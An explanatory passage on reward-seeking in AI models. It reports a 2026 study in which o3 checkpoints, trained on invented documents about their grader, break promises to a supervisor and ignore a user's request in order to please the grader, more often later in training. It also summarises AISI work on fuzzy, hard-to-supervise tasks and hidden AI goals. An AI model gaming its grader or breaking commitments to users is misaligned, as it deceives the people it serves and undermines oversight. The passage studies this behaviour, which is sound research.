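A model may also learn to pursue, for its own sake, the approval of the grader (whatever scores the model's answers). As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that pursues what users want behaves the same as one that pursues the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell the two apart.

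They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish. If a model follows its grader, the copies should behave differently.

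Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On some other tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number while a visible note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number, which satisfies the user's request to degree 0.

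If a model behaves this way, a more accurate membership function in the grader would improve its behaviour only where it expects that grader to score it. Its behaviour without a grader, or with one it expects to reward something else, would depend on what else it had learned. These results come from models without safety training, so they don't show how common such behaviour is in the products people use.

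### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss tasks that have no reliable score. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success on which experts agree, as proving a theorem does. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't state exact rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but they recognize buses reliably. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong.

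Whether something is "fuzzy" in this sense doesn't depend on whether it is vague. "Close to the station" is vague, but a traveller can look at a map and say whether a hotel suits her. Whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals may have a definite answer in most cases, but the people assessing the system may have no reliable way to find it. Bowkis and colleagues focus on this second difficulty because developers hope to hand much of the research on making later systems safe to AI systems.

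Soft reward targets don't solve this problem. Averaging the ratings of many reviewers removes their random errors but keeps the errors they share. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. A panel of them would have given a high average score to a paper that assumed the aether exists and a low one to a paper that denied it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes this worse, because a model that learns from human approval will stop making the errors that reviewers catch but keep making the ones they miss.

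They consider two alternatives. Developers could train models on tasks that people can check and hope that good work carries over to tasks people can't check. They could also break a hard judgment into easier parts, as a rubric does, but then someone has to combine the parts correctly. For example, suppose a safety assessment uses ten tests, each with a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if the tests fail independently, but 30% if they always fail together.
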